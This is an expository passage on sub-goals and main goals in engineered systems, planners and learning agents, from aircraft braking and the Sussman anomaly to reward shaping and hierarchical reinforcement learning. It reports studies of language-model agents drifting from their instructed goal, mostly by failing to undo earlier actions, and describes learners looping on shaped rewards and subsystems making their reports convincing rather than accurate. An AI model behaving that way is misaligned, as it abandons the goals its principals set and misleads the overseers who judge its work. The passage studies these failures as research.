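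The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and the design of the braking system as a factor that affected their actions. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, well above the 10-knot limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing.

Leyman (1996) pointed out in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that nobody can judge whether such effects matter without numbers. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the aircraft slowed by about 1.9 metres per second each second between the left gear's contact and the end of the runway. If it had slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have stopped about 40 metres before the end. The commission's average for braking was slightly higher, which gives a margin of about 200 metres. Both estimates are generous because the crew selected reverse thrust only after about four seconds. The delay may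 well have made the difference between stopping and running off the end, but only because the high speed and late touchdown had already used up most of the runway.

The case also shows how a "complete" set of obstacles can miss the cause of a failure. Van Lamsweerde and Letier use a simplified version of a real aircraft incident in which the reversers depend on turning wheels. They list three obstacles: the wheels aren't out, they are blocked, or the aircraft is aquaplaning. This set is complete if the wheels always turn when none of these obstacles occurs. But at Warsaw the reversers depended on the shock absorbers, and none of the three obstacles explains why the reversers stayed locked. Engineers with the wrong model of the braking system could prove that their list was complete and still miss the light load on the left gear.

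The commission recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override for spoilers and reversers. An override would remove this obstacle but bring back the danger of a crew deploying them in the air, so engineers would have to analyse the new design too.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, probably registered contact with the ground too early, rather than too late as at Warsaw. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Investigators thought the most likely explanation for the loss was that the legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, and that the software later accepted this signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, points out that the legs and the software both behaved as specified, but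 the designers hadn't accounted for how they would interact. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers can't establish it by checking each component against its own specification.

### Switching when an assumption turns out to be false

Designers cannot settle some assumptions before a system runs, but the system can test them while it runs. Kristopher Welsh, Pete Sawyer and Nelly Bencomo proposed adding "claims" to goal models for this purpose. A claim records an assumption that led the designers to prefer one alternative to another. If monitoring shows that the claim is false, the software re-evaluates the alternatives and can switch to a different one.

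They applied the idea to GridStix, a network of sensors along a river that warns of floods. Its sensors can exchange data by Wi-Fi or by Bluetooth, which uses less power. The designers might choose Bluetooth for calm weather based on the claim that it loses few messages. The network can count lost messages and, if there are too many, drop the claim and switch to Wi-Fi.

As with wrong estimates, a false claim does more harm if the main goal depends on it than if it only affects the ranking. If Bluetooth doesn't save power as claimed, the device wastes battery life, but if it doesn't deliver warnings reliably, people may not be warned. The link's performance in a flood is hard to predict from the number of messages lost on calm days, and a count taken during the flood may come too late.

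Monitoring also has to allow for chance. One lost message in a thousand doesn't make a link unreliable, and a system that switched after every loss might keep switching indefinitely.

### From obstacle rates to the main goal

A method published in 2017 measures how often obstacles occur and calculates what that means for the main goal. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, give each important goal a required rate, such as "ambulances arrive on time in at least 80 per cent of cases". The system then repeats the following steps:

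1. Observe the system at regular intervals. At each observation, start a monitor for each lowest-level obstacle, which eventually returns "true" if the obstacle occurs and "false" if it doesn't. Until then, the result is inconclusive.
2. For each state in which monitors started, divide the number of "true" results by the number of "true" and "false" results. The highest of these fractions is the obstacle's rate.
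3. Combine the obstacles' rates to estimate how often the main goal holds.
4. If the estimate is below the required rate, choose other countermeasures from a prepared list and deploy them.

Taking the highest fraction gives a cautious estimate, but the rate can fluctuate when there are few observations. In their illustration, an obstacle's rate falls from 100 to 50 per cent over eight observations. They recommend collecting enough data before the system changes anything.

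For the third step, software works out in advance which combinations of obstacles would defeat the main goal. In one example, either of two obstacles is enough, and they have rates of 5 and 2 per cent. The chance that at least one occurs is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, so the goal holds in 93.1 per cent of cases. This would call for a change if the required rate were 95 per cent, but not if it were 92. (The paper has a slip here and asks for a change at 92.)

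That calculation treats the obstacles as independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a main goal needs four sub-goals, the four together are enough, and each holds 95 per cent of the time. The rate for the main goal then depends on whether the failures tend to coincide:

| How the failures are related | How often all four sub-goals hold |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80% |
| They are independent | 0.95⁴ ≈ 81.5% |
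| They always coincide | 95% |

The four separate rates are therefore compatible with anything from 80 to 95 per cent. A designer who needs the main goal to hold 90 per cent of the time can't tell from them whether it will. She needs to know how often all four hold in the same run.

When sub-goals tend to fail together, an agent that needs all of them fails less often than it would if the failures were independent, but an agent that relies on one as a backup for another fails more often. If a taxi and a bus each fail 5 per cent of the time, both fail in 0.25 per cent of cases if the failures are independent, but in 5 per cent if the same flooded road always stops them both. The spoilers' two conditions at Warsaw could also fail together.

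Countermeasures can also interfere with one another. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde modelled a flood-warning system that had to meet its main goal in 80 per cent of cases. Without countermeasures, it did so in 52 per cent. The best choice of countermeasures cost 2 units and raised the rate to 81 per cent. Another choice cost 4 units and reached 77 per cent, so deploying more countermeasures isn't always safer.

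They evaluated the method on a simulation of ambulance dispatching in Brussels, with 15 ambulances and about 100 incidents over four hours. The model had 44 goals and 158 lowest-level obstacles. The system updated its monitors every second and compared the main rates with the required ones every five minutes. They ran three scenarios:

- In the rush hour, more ambulances got stuck in traffic. The system began to send another ambulance when one was stuck, and it also relaxed a goal to allow more time for the drive to hospital.
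- During the day, staff preferred to return to their station between incidents, so the required rate for that goal rose from 50 to 80 per cent. The system began to choose ambulances that were already at a station.
- Late at night, staff forgot to press their status buttons, and the system began to detect their status automatically.

In each scenario, the rate rose back above its threshold. Choosing the countermeasures took about two minutes, and because the simulation ran ten times faster than real time, there was a visible delay before the system adapted.

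These results show that the parts work together, but they are weaker evidence about real ambulances. The simulated difficulties matched obstacles already in the model, and suitable countermeasures were ready. In the rush-hour scenario, part of the improvement also came from changing the goal to allow more time for the drive. That change may be sensible, but it doesn't get a patient to hospital any sooner, and a designer who sees only the recovered rate could easily miss this.

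### Obstacles that nobody foresaw

Critics can object that these methods only work for obstacles somebody has thought of. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde leave "unknown unknowns" to future research, and their system chooses among countermeasures that engineers prepared earlier. If no combination of countermeasures is good enough, the system can prompt a person to intervene, but only if its own estimate shows a problem.

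The objection is stronger than it first appears, because the system uses the obstacles in its model to calculate how often the main goal holds, instead of observing it. An obstacle missing from the model adds nothing to the calculated risk, so the estimate could stay at 93 per cent while most ambulances arrived late.

Checking the main goal directly would help here. If the model predicts that 93 per cent of ambulances will arrive on time and only 70 per cent do, something in the model is wrong. An obstacle may be missing, a monitor may be faulty, or the calculation may have treated related obstacles as independent. The discrepancy doesn't identify the cause, but it is a reason for the designer to stop relying on the estimate. Van Lamsweerde and Letier use a similar idea at design time. They end a list of obstacles with the case where the goal fails although none of the others has occurred,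 and then investigate what could cause that.

A system can sometimes recover from a failure without knowing its cause. One proposed remedy for the ambulance service is to allocate another ambulance whenever the first doesn't respond to its order. This works whether the printer jammed, the radio failed or something unforeseen happened, as long as the system notices the missing response and there is still time to send another ambulance. Unforeseen causes are much more dangerous when their effects are invisible or immediate. For example, a correct diagnosis that takes nine seconds may come too late on a short runway.

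The objection rules out a guarantee based on a list of obstacles alone. The list is still useful because each obstacle that engineers find and resolve removes one way for the main goal to fail. Checks on the main goal can catch some of the other failures.

Language-model agents need to do this analysis during the run, because nobody can list in advance the obstacles to a sub-goal that an agent writes as it works. The planner in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* already has to separate observed facts from uncertain assumptions. An agent could also negate each assumption and look for a test that would reveal, before it acts, whether the assumption is false.

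The agent that paid Alex twice assumed that the error message meant no money had moved. Considering the opposite, that the payment went through despite the error, suggests the test the agent skipped, which was to look up past payments before trying again. This step takes little effort, but it wouldn't restore the guarantee, because a language model may still overlook an assumption or invent a false fact about how payments work.

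## Sub-goals that conflict or outlast their purpose

Even when every assumption about the world is true, an agent can achieve each of its sub-goals without all of them ever being true at the same time. This happened through an accident of timing when the taxi left before the father came down. Some sub-goals conflict more directly, because achieving one undoes another. Others become obstacles once they have served their purpose, because the agent keeps pursuing them.

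### Two sub-goals and three blocks

The standard example is a puzzle that Gerald Sussman described in 1973, in his research on planning programs at MIT. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C is on top of A. The agent has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. It can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. Suppose it takes "A on B" and "B on C" as its sub-goals and starts with the first:

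| Move | A on B | B on C |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with C on A | false | false |
| 1. C to the table | false | false |
| 2. A onto B | true | false |
| 3. A back to the table | false | false |
| 4. B onto C | false | true |

The agent needs move 3 because it can't move B while A is on top. After move 4 it has achieved both sub-goals, and could truthfully have reported each one when it did, but the tower has never existed. Building it takes a fifth move, putting A back onto B.

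If the agent starts with "B on C" instead, the quickest way to achieve it is to put B straight onto C, which is still on A. To free A, the agent then has to take B off again and move C to the table. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, gives the remaining moves: B onto C again, then A onto B. This plan also takes five moves.

Three moves are enough: C from A to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first move frees A for the sub-goal "A on B", but the second completes "B on C" before A is moved, so an agent that finishes one sub-goal before it starts the other won't find this plan. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, traced how an early planner called STRIPS arrived at the five-step version. His own program, INTERPLAN, looked for the step that had undone an earlier sub-goal and moved it ahead of that sub-goal. Here that step is freeing A,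 and moving it forward gives the three-move plan.

Nau points out that the puzzle matters only to people who mind a wasteful plan. That is true of blocks, which the agent can always put back, but only if it tests both sub-goals together at the end. An agent that checks them off one by one stops after move 4. Some actions can't be undone. Tate mentions the problem of swapping the values of two computer registers. If X holds 3 and Y holds 7, copying Y into X achieves the sub-goal "X holds 7" but destroys the only copy of the 3 that Y was supposed to get.

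### Serialisable sub-goals

In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) calls a set of sub-goals serialisable if an agent can satisfy them in some order without violating any it has already satisfied. The two sub-goals of the tower don't meet this condition. "A on B" can't come first, and "B on C" can come first only if the agent has already moved C off A.

Korf argues that this conflict comes from the choice of sub-goals rather than from the blocks. If the agent adds the sub-goal "C on the table" and achieves it first, it can build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything. The extra sub-goal is logically redundant, because with only three blocks C must be on the table whenever A is on B and B is on C. An engineer who wanted a minimal refinement would delete it and lose the safe order.

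*A candidate set based analysis of subgoal interactions* (1996) contrasts Korf's approach to sub-goal interactions, which examines the possible states of the world, with later approaches that examine how the planner works. It proposes examining the plans that each sub-goal leaves open instead. On this view, the sub-goal "B on C" is harmless in itself, and problems arise when a planner commits to putting B on C before moving C.

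For some problems, nobody has found a convenient extra sub-goal. Korf's example is Rubik's Cube, with sub-goals such as putting each small cube in its proper place. Every published solution he knew of disturbs pieces already in place, at least temporarily. His program learns fixed sequences of moves that may break earlier sub-goals partway through, but each sequence ends with those sub-goals restored and one more satisfied.

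Korf also tested whether the number of satisfied sub-goals indicates progress. He computed the distance to the solution from all 3,674,160 states of the 2 × 2 × 2 cube. The overall average is 8.76 moves, and the average for states with a given number of correctly placed pieces was within about 10 per cent of that for almost every number. The states that looked closest to the solution were further from it than average. A designer who knew only that six of eight pieces were in place could infer almost nothing about how many moves remained.

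### Saying when each sub-goal must hold

The tower fails after move 4 because "each sub-goal was true at some point" is weaker than "all were true at some point". In the notation used for the ambulance goal:

◊(A on B) ∧ ◊(B on C) ⊭ ◊(A on B ∧ B on C)

A designer can close this gap by putting times into the sub-goals. If they are "A is on B at noon" and "B is on C at noon", an agent that achieves each one has a tower at noon, so the premise of joint satisfaction is unnecessary. Whether the sub-goals fit together becomes part of the sufficiency question, which a proof or a search for counterexamples can settle. If the sub-goals can't be true together, the consistency check shows this before the agent moves a block.

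Requiring a sub-goal to stay true for a fixed time is often more than the designer needs. Tate calls the time an achieved sub-goal has to stay true its "holding period". In the tower example, B has to stay on C from the moment the agent relies on it until A is in place. Persistence served the same purpose in the train example, with the same delay before the agent can report success.

Sussman's program HACKER already did something like this at run time. It recorded the sub-goals it had achieved and checked for actions that would violate them. When it found one, it tried the sub-goals in the other order. When that failed too, it allowed the violation and produced the same five-step plan as STRIPS. So detecting a conflict doesn't resolve it if the planner can only reorder whole sub-goals.

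### Plans that run in parallel

Belief-desire-intention agents often pursue several goals at once, with a separate plan for each. Every plan may work on its own, but a step of one can undo a condition that another still needs. Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, proposed a way to prevent this:

1. For each goal, summarise what its plans require and what effects they have. An effect is definite if every way of achieving the goal produces it, and potential if only some ways do.
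2. While the agent runs, keep a record of the conditions that its current goals depend on.
3. Before starting another goal or plan, compare its effects with that record, and postpone it if it would undo a protected condition.

Suppose the clinic program must also update the software on the father's phone. The taxi plan needs the phone on until he is in the car. If every way of updating restarts the phone, the program should wait until he has left. If one way doesn't, the program can use that one immediately.

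This protects only the conditions and effects somebody has listed. The summaries can also grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans, and if two goals each protect what the other has to change, both may stay blocked forever. Agent programmers haven't generally adopted such methods. Winikoff's later paper, *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, called agent platforms "surprisingly naive in their handling of interactions between goals". A language-model agent that writes its plan in prose has no list of effects to compare, although a designer could ask for one.

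### Sub-goals that become ends in themselves

The sub-goals discussed so far were each worth achieving but hard to achieve together. A sub-goal can also stop being worth achieving while someone is still pursuing it. The sociologist Robert Merton described this in organisations in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A bureaucracy needs officials who follow its rules reliably, so it trains them to feel strongly about the rules and ties their careers to compliance. The officials then come to treat following the rules as the aim, even when doing so defeats the rules' purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew over the South Pole with the American explorer Richard Byrd. Officials held that Balchen's time in Antarctica with Byrd's expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence he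 needed for American citizenship.

Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Subsystem Alignment* (2018) that something similar can happen inside a single agent. Their longer paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019), repeats the argument with the example of an agent that builds houses and gives one of its parts the job of building stairs. The part is useful only if its problem is smaller than the whole, so its objective can't be the complete goal of building a good house. If the part is good at optimising, it may find solutions that do well on its objective at the expense of whatever that objective leaves out.

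Suppose the part of an agent that designs a house's stairs tries to make them as comfortable as possible. Fifteen steps that are each 25 centimetres deep take up 3.75 metres of floor. At 40 centimetres they are gentler to climb, but they take up 6 metres, which may be the length of the living room. The deeper steps satisfy the sub-goal better but make the house worse. Demski and Garrabrant add that if the rest of the agent judges a part by its reports, that part has an incentive to make those reports convincing as well as to do the job. They would like sub-goals to "point back" to the main goal, so that the part pursues better stairs only as part of a better house, but they don't know how to arrange this without giving the part the whole problem again.

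### Shah's reply

In a comment on *Subsystem Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the argument assumes parts with long-term goals of their own. An agent could instead pursue a sub-goal for a limited time, with a limited set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. His example is writing a blog post. While he writes, he aims for a good post and rarely thinks about his wider goals, but he doesn't recheck every word or pack as much information as possible into each sentence.

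The reply shows that conflict isn't inevitable, but each kind of limit leaves a gap. A time limit bounds how long a sub-goal can outlast its purpose, but a part can do a lot of damage quickly, and its effects remain after it stops. If the clinic cancels the appointment at 8:30, a program that is allowed to work on "taxi at the door" until nine can still send a taxi nobody needs. A better rule is to drop the sub-goal as soon as its parent goal is achieved or abandoned, with the time limit as a backstop.

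Limits on actions work well where the designer knows which actions could hurt the main goal. A stair-builder that may use only a strip of floor 4 metres long can't take over the living room. Another commenter on the post, nostalgebraist, describes a model from his own work that can only choose which items to show a user. Even a far more intelligent system in its place could do little harm through that output. But the stair-builder could still use up the timber meant for the roof if nobody has limited its timber, so this safeguard depends on foresight, just as a list of obstacles does.

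In his reply, Shah suggests that he may judge a strategy he hasn't used before by his overall goals, and not only by the goal of writing a good post. If so, he keeps his wider goals while pursuing the sub-goal and applies them when the situation is new, which is when a narrow sub-goal is most likely to mislead. An agent built this way has to be able to recognise that a strategy is new and evaluate it against the main goal. Shah doesn't explain in his comment how to build either ability.

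Demski and Garrabrant concede that the problem may not be so hard for sub-goals that an AI sets up explicitly. They worry mainly about parts that nobody designed, such as those that arise when a search process or training produces a system with its own aims. An agent that writes down its sub-goals can usually change them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that an entity can choose its own sub-goals but can't simply change the goals of another entity that works for it. If the clinic program hands "taxi at the door" to a second agent, it can't enforce a limit on time or actions unless it can also stop that agent or withdraw its tools.

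### Can a language model return to its original goal?

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models drop an instrumental goal, one that temporarily serves the main goal, when it is no longer needed. They studied this as part of goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with the main goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The instructions told the agent to maximise profit first, as a step towards that goal, until the fund reached a target such as $5 billion in assets.

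The simulation reached the target after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 trading quarters, whatever the agent did. The agent then had to look up the fund's assets, notice that the first phase was over and switch back. Arike and colleagues scored the next ten quarters, with 20 runs for each length. Stocks were either profitable or low in emissions, so no purchase could serve both goals. One score measures drift through action, meaning how much less of its available money the agent put into low-emission stocks than in a control run without the first phase. If the share was 80 per cent in the control run and 60 per cent after the first phase, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The other score measures drift through inaction, meaning how much more of the final portfolio was in high-emission stocks than in the control run. The instructions explicitly required the agent to sell those stocks.

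All four models drifted more after longer first phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Its one notable lapse was a score of 0.72 for inaction after 64 quarters, when messages from stakeholders also urged it to keep pursuing profit. Across models, inaction was a bigger problem than wrong purchases. In runs without such messages, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks but kept more of its old ones as the first phase grew longer.

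In these runs the agents fully achieved the instrumental goal, but the resulting portfolio was still full of high-emission stocks when the main goal required getting rid of them. A plan with a temporary sub-goal needs another sub-goal to undo its results. The agents' instructions included one, but the agents didn't carry it out.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and swapped the roles of the two goals, so that the agent first minimised emissions and then had to return to pursuing profit. It also added a harder version, in which GPT-4o mini ran the first phase and ten further quarters before a newer model took over with that whole history in its context.

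| First phase | Who ran it | Newer models that returned to the main goal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 quarters | The same model | All but Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5, with little or no drift |
| 32 quarters | The same model | Most, with low drift; Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse |
| 16 quarters | GPT-4o mini | Only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did so consistently |
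| 32 quarters | GPT-4o mini | Only GPT-5.1 did so consistently |

The newer models nearly always identified which goal now applied. In the harder version, they typically invested new money correctly but did not sell the stocks left over from the first phase. Arike and colleagues found the same failure through inaction.

Menon and colleagues ran a similar test in a simulated emergency department, where the agent set the order of a queue of patients. In that test, only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The results therefore depend a good deal on the task, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the measured drift may also come from unclear instructions, which an agent can misread without forgetting its goal. In a related test, GPT-5-mini followed the main goal perfectly only when the prompt specified that the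 budget included stocks the fund already held, not just new money.

These experiments bear on Shah's reply, because the sub-goal had a clear end and the agents were told to stop there. A limit that an agent must apply to itself can fail even when the agent knows about it. Arike and colleagues varied one thing at a time to find the cause. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the portfolio but deleted the record of the first phase, drift no longer rose with the length of that phase. They conclude that the models were largely imitating their own earlier behaviour, although some of their evidence is only suggestive.

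If that is right, software can enforce the end of a sub-goal by starting the next phase with a fresh record that contains the main goal and the current state of the world. This also makes sense when one agent takes over from another, since the newer models picked up drift from GPT-4o mini's history. But a fresh record discards information the agent may need, such as which coworkers it has already paid, so the software has to pass that on separately.

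Clearing the record helps only when the designer knows a phase has ended. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift can build up from actions that each look plausible, and that a check before the agent declares completion may reveal it only after much wasted effort. It proposes training a second agent to watch the first and correct it during the run. That agent would have to judge each step by the main goal, because a step that looks wrong for the main goal may look sensible for the current sub-goal.

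## Rewarding a learning agent for reaching sub-goals

Rewarding an agent for reaching a sub-goal during training can also cause the sub-goal to displace the main goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward *k* steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 10 counts as 9.5 if it comes one step from now and about 6 if it comes ten steps from now.

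Here the designer states the goal as a reward. If the agent gets a reward only for reaching the main goal, it may act for a very long time before receiving one, and then it can't easily tell which of its earlier actions helped. Designers therefore often add bonuses for sub-goals, which is called reward shaping. They train the agent on the sum of the main reward and the bonuses but judge it by the main reward alone, as Bahrpeyma explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

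### A loop that pays more than the goal

Suppose an agent is one step away from the main goal, which pays 10 and ends the run. One step in the other direction is a sub-goal that pays 1 on every visit. The agent can visit the sub-goal, step back and repeat. With γ = 0.95, these visits are worth:

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 10.26

The optimal policy is to go back and forth to the sub-goal forever, even though the agent could reach the main goal immediately for a reward of 10. Visiting the sub-goal once and then going to the main goal is worth 1 + 0.9025 × 10 = 10.025, which is more than going straight to the main goal. The agent faces the same choice each time it steps back, so it never stops putting off the main goal.

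A smaller bonus helps only if the goal is close enough. At 0.5 a visit, the loop is worth 5.13, so an agent next to the goal would take the reward of 10 for reaching it. But if the agent needs 20 more steps before the one that reaches the goal, that reward is worth only about 3.6, and the agent would choose the loop. The problem is worse for a more patient agent. With γ = 0.99, even the smaller bonus makes the loop worth about 25. To choose a safe bonus, the designer would have to know how far the agent can be from the goal, which she often doesn't.

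In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same danger for a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball, since the bonuses can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

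### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher for states that she thinks are more promising. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives this bonus on top of the main reward:

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

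The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with these bonuses is also optimal without them, and vice versa.

In the loop, let the sub-goal have potential 1 and every other state potential 0. The agent gets 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95 for reaching the sub-goal and 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1 for leaving it. It leaves one step later, so the −1 counts as −0.95, and the visit earns nothing. The table compares this with two simpler schemes:

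| Bonus | On arrival | On leaving | Value of one visit | Value of the endless loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per visit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10.26 |
| 1 per visit, repaid on leaving | 1 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) | 0.95 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the bonus back one step later still leaves the agent with a small net gain, because discounting makes the later loss count for less. The γ in the formula removes this gain.

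The general proof uses the same cancellation. Over three moves, the discounted bonuses are:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. As the run gets longer, the remaining term γᵀΦ(*s*ₜ) shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses therefore change the value of every policy by the same amount and can't affect which one is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

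Potentials can also represent a sequence of sub-goals. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order on a grid and then reach a goal. One potential they used was −(5 − *n* − 0.5)/5 × *t*, where *n* is the number of flags collected so far and *t* is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If *t* is 50 and the potential at the goal is set to 0, the potential is −45 at the start, −35 after the first flag and −5 after the fourth. Because the task has no discounting, the bonuses on every route that reaches the goal add up to 45. The agent therefore receives some reward earlier, as it collects flags, without the bonuses favouring any of these routes over another.

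The guarantee has several conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state. If a bonus depends on which flags the agent has collected, the state has to record them.
- The potential stays fixed during training. Later work allows it to change, but each bonus must then combine the old potential of the state the agent leaves with the new potential of the state it enters.
- In a task that never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.
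- In a task that ends, the usual rule is that every final state has potential 0.

The last condition is easy to violate. Suppose a run can also end in a dead end to which the designer has given a potential of 20. The agent receives 0.95 × 20 = 19 for entering it and doesn't lose that reward later, because the run ends there. It therefore gets more reward from the dead end than the 10 it would get from the main goal.

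Other kinds of bonus aren't always harmful. But according to *Robusta* (2021), Ng and colleagues proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment and some main reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. A designer who wants to use such a bonus therefore needs an argument that it is harmless in her particular environment. A method published in 2015 was meant to get around this restriction by converting any bonus into a potential that also depended on the agent's action and on time. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the method could still change the optimal policy.

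The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of estimated values, adding these bonuses has the same effect as starting the table at Φ instead of at zero. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is. Learning is faster if that guess is good, and slower if it is bad because experience has to correct it. This explanation is incomplete for neural networks. Bahrpeyma describes experiments in which adding a constant to every potential measurably changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

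The theorem ensures that rewarding sub-goals doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent that reaches them will achieve the main goal. While the agent is still learning, it may reach every sub-goal and miss the main goal. Once it has learned the optimal policy, it will skip any rewarded sub-goal that doesn't help.

### Managers and sub-managers

Some designers want parts of an agent to pursue their sub-goals regardless of the main goal. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton built an agent as a hierarchy of managers. Each manager sets a smaller task for the one below, and only the lowest level acts in the world. Under a rule called "reward hiding", a manager rewards its sub-manager for completing the assigned task, even if setting that task was a mistake. It gives no reward for a failed task, even if the sub-manager's actions achieved the manager's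 own goal. In a feudal version of the clinic program, the part that orders taxis would be rewarded for ordering one even if the clinic had cancelled the appointment, but would get no reward for having a neighbour drive the father instead.

This design is used because managers also start out ignorant. Early in training they often set useless tasks and the agent rarely reaches the main goal, so sub-managers rewarded only for the main goal would have almost nothing to learn from. Under reward hiding, sub-managers can become good at carrying out tasks before the agent has ever reached the main goal. Managers, meanwhile, learn which tasks are useful to set, and they learn only from occasions when their sub-managers completed the assigned tasks. Otherwise, a manager might credit its task with a result that its sub-manager reached by doing something else.

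Dayan and Hinton tested the idea on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they divided into quarters, then divided each quarter again, and so on. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search within the current one. The feudal agent was slower than an ordinary learner at first, because it had to learn not to attempt impossible moves, but later it found the goal in far fewer steps. The pattern was similar after they moved the goal, since the lower levels had already learned to navigate the maze. They did little tuning of either learner, and they advise care in interpreting the results.

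This arrangement leaves the managers responsible for choosing tasks that are sufficient for the main goal. A sub-manager can complete a badly chosen task, and only rewards passed down from the top can correct the choice, which takes many attempts. Even after training, the maze agent went north from one square when south was better, because of the way the maze was divided. Dayan and Hinton concede that a sub-manager could sometimes do better if it knew what its manager was trying to achieve, though in the extreme case each sub-manager would face the whole problem again, as with the stair-builder.

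### Leaving by the nearest door

The detour in the maze is an example of a general problem, and Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* defines terms for describing it. A designer's hierarchy of sub-tasks limits which policies an agent can follow, and a hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of those allowed. A policy is recursively optimal if each sub-task's policy is optimal for that sub-task, given the policies of the sub-tasks below it.

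His example is a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Every move costs 1. The sub-task "exit" ends when the robot leaves the left room, and "go to goal" ends when it reaches the goal. There are two doors. From just outside the upper door the goal is 2 moves away, and from just outside the lower door it is 6. Suppose the robot is 3 moves from leaving by the upper door and 1 move from leaving by the lower:

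| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Upper | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The best policy for "exit" takes the lower door, and the best policy for "go to goal" then takes the shortest path from there. The robot performs each sub-task optimally, but the whole journey takes two moves more than necessary. A designer who only wants the robot to reach the goal still gets that, only later. But if the stated goal is to arrive within six moves, the robot fails even though it performs both sub-tasks perfectly.

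The robot would choose correctly if "exit" ended with an extra reward of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one. It would then compare −5 with −7 and take the upper door. But those extra rewards are the values of the rest of the journey, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance. An algorithm by Dean and Lin starts with estimates of them, solves the sub-tasks, updates the estimates and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the whole problem without sub-tasks. Another option is to include the robot's destination in the sub-task. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a designer can add the relevant information to some sub-tasks and not others.

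Dietterich aims for recursive optimality despite its weakness, because an agent can then learn a sub-task once and reuse it wherever it comes up. The more the solution to a sub-task depends on its surroundings, the less it can be reused. To keep the extra rewards out of the parent task's calculations, his algorithm learns two sets of values for a sub-task. The agent uses the set that includes the extra rewards to choose actions within the sub-task, and the set without them to calculate how much the sub-task is worth to the parent task.

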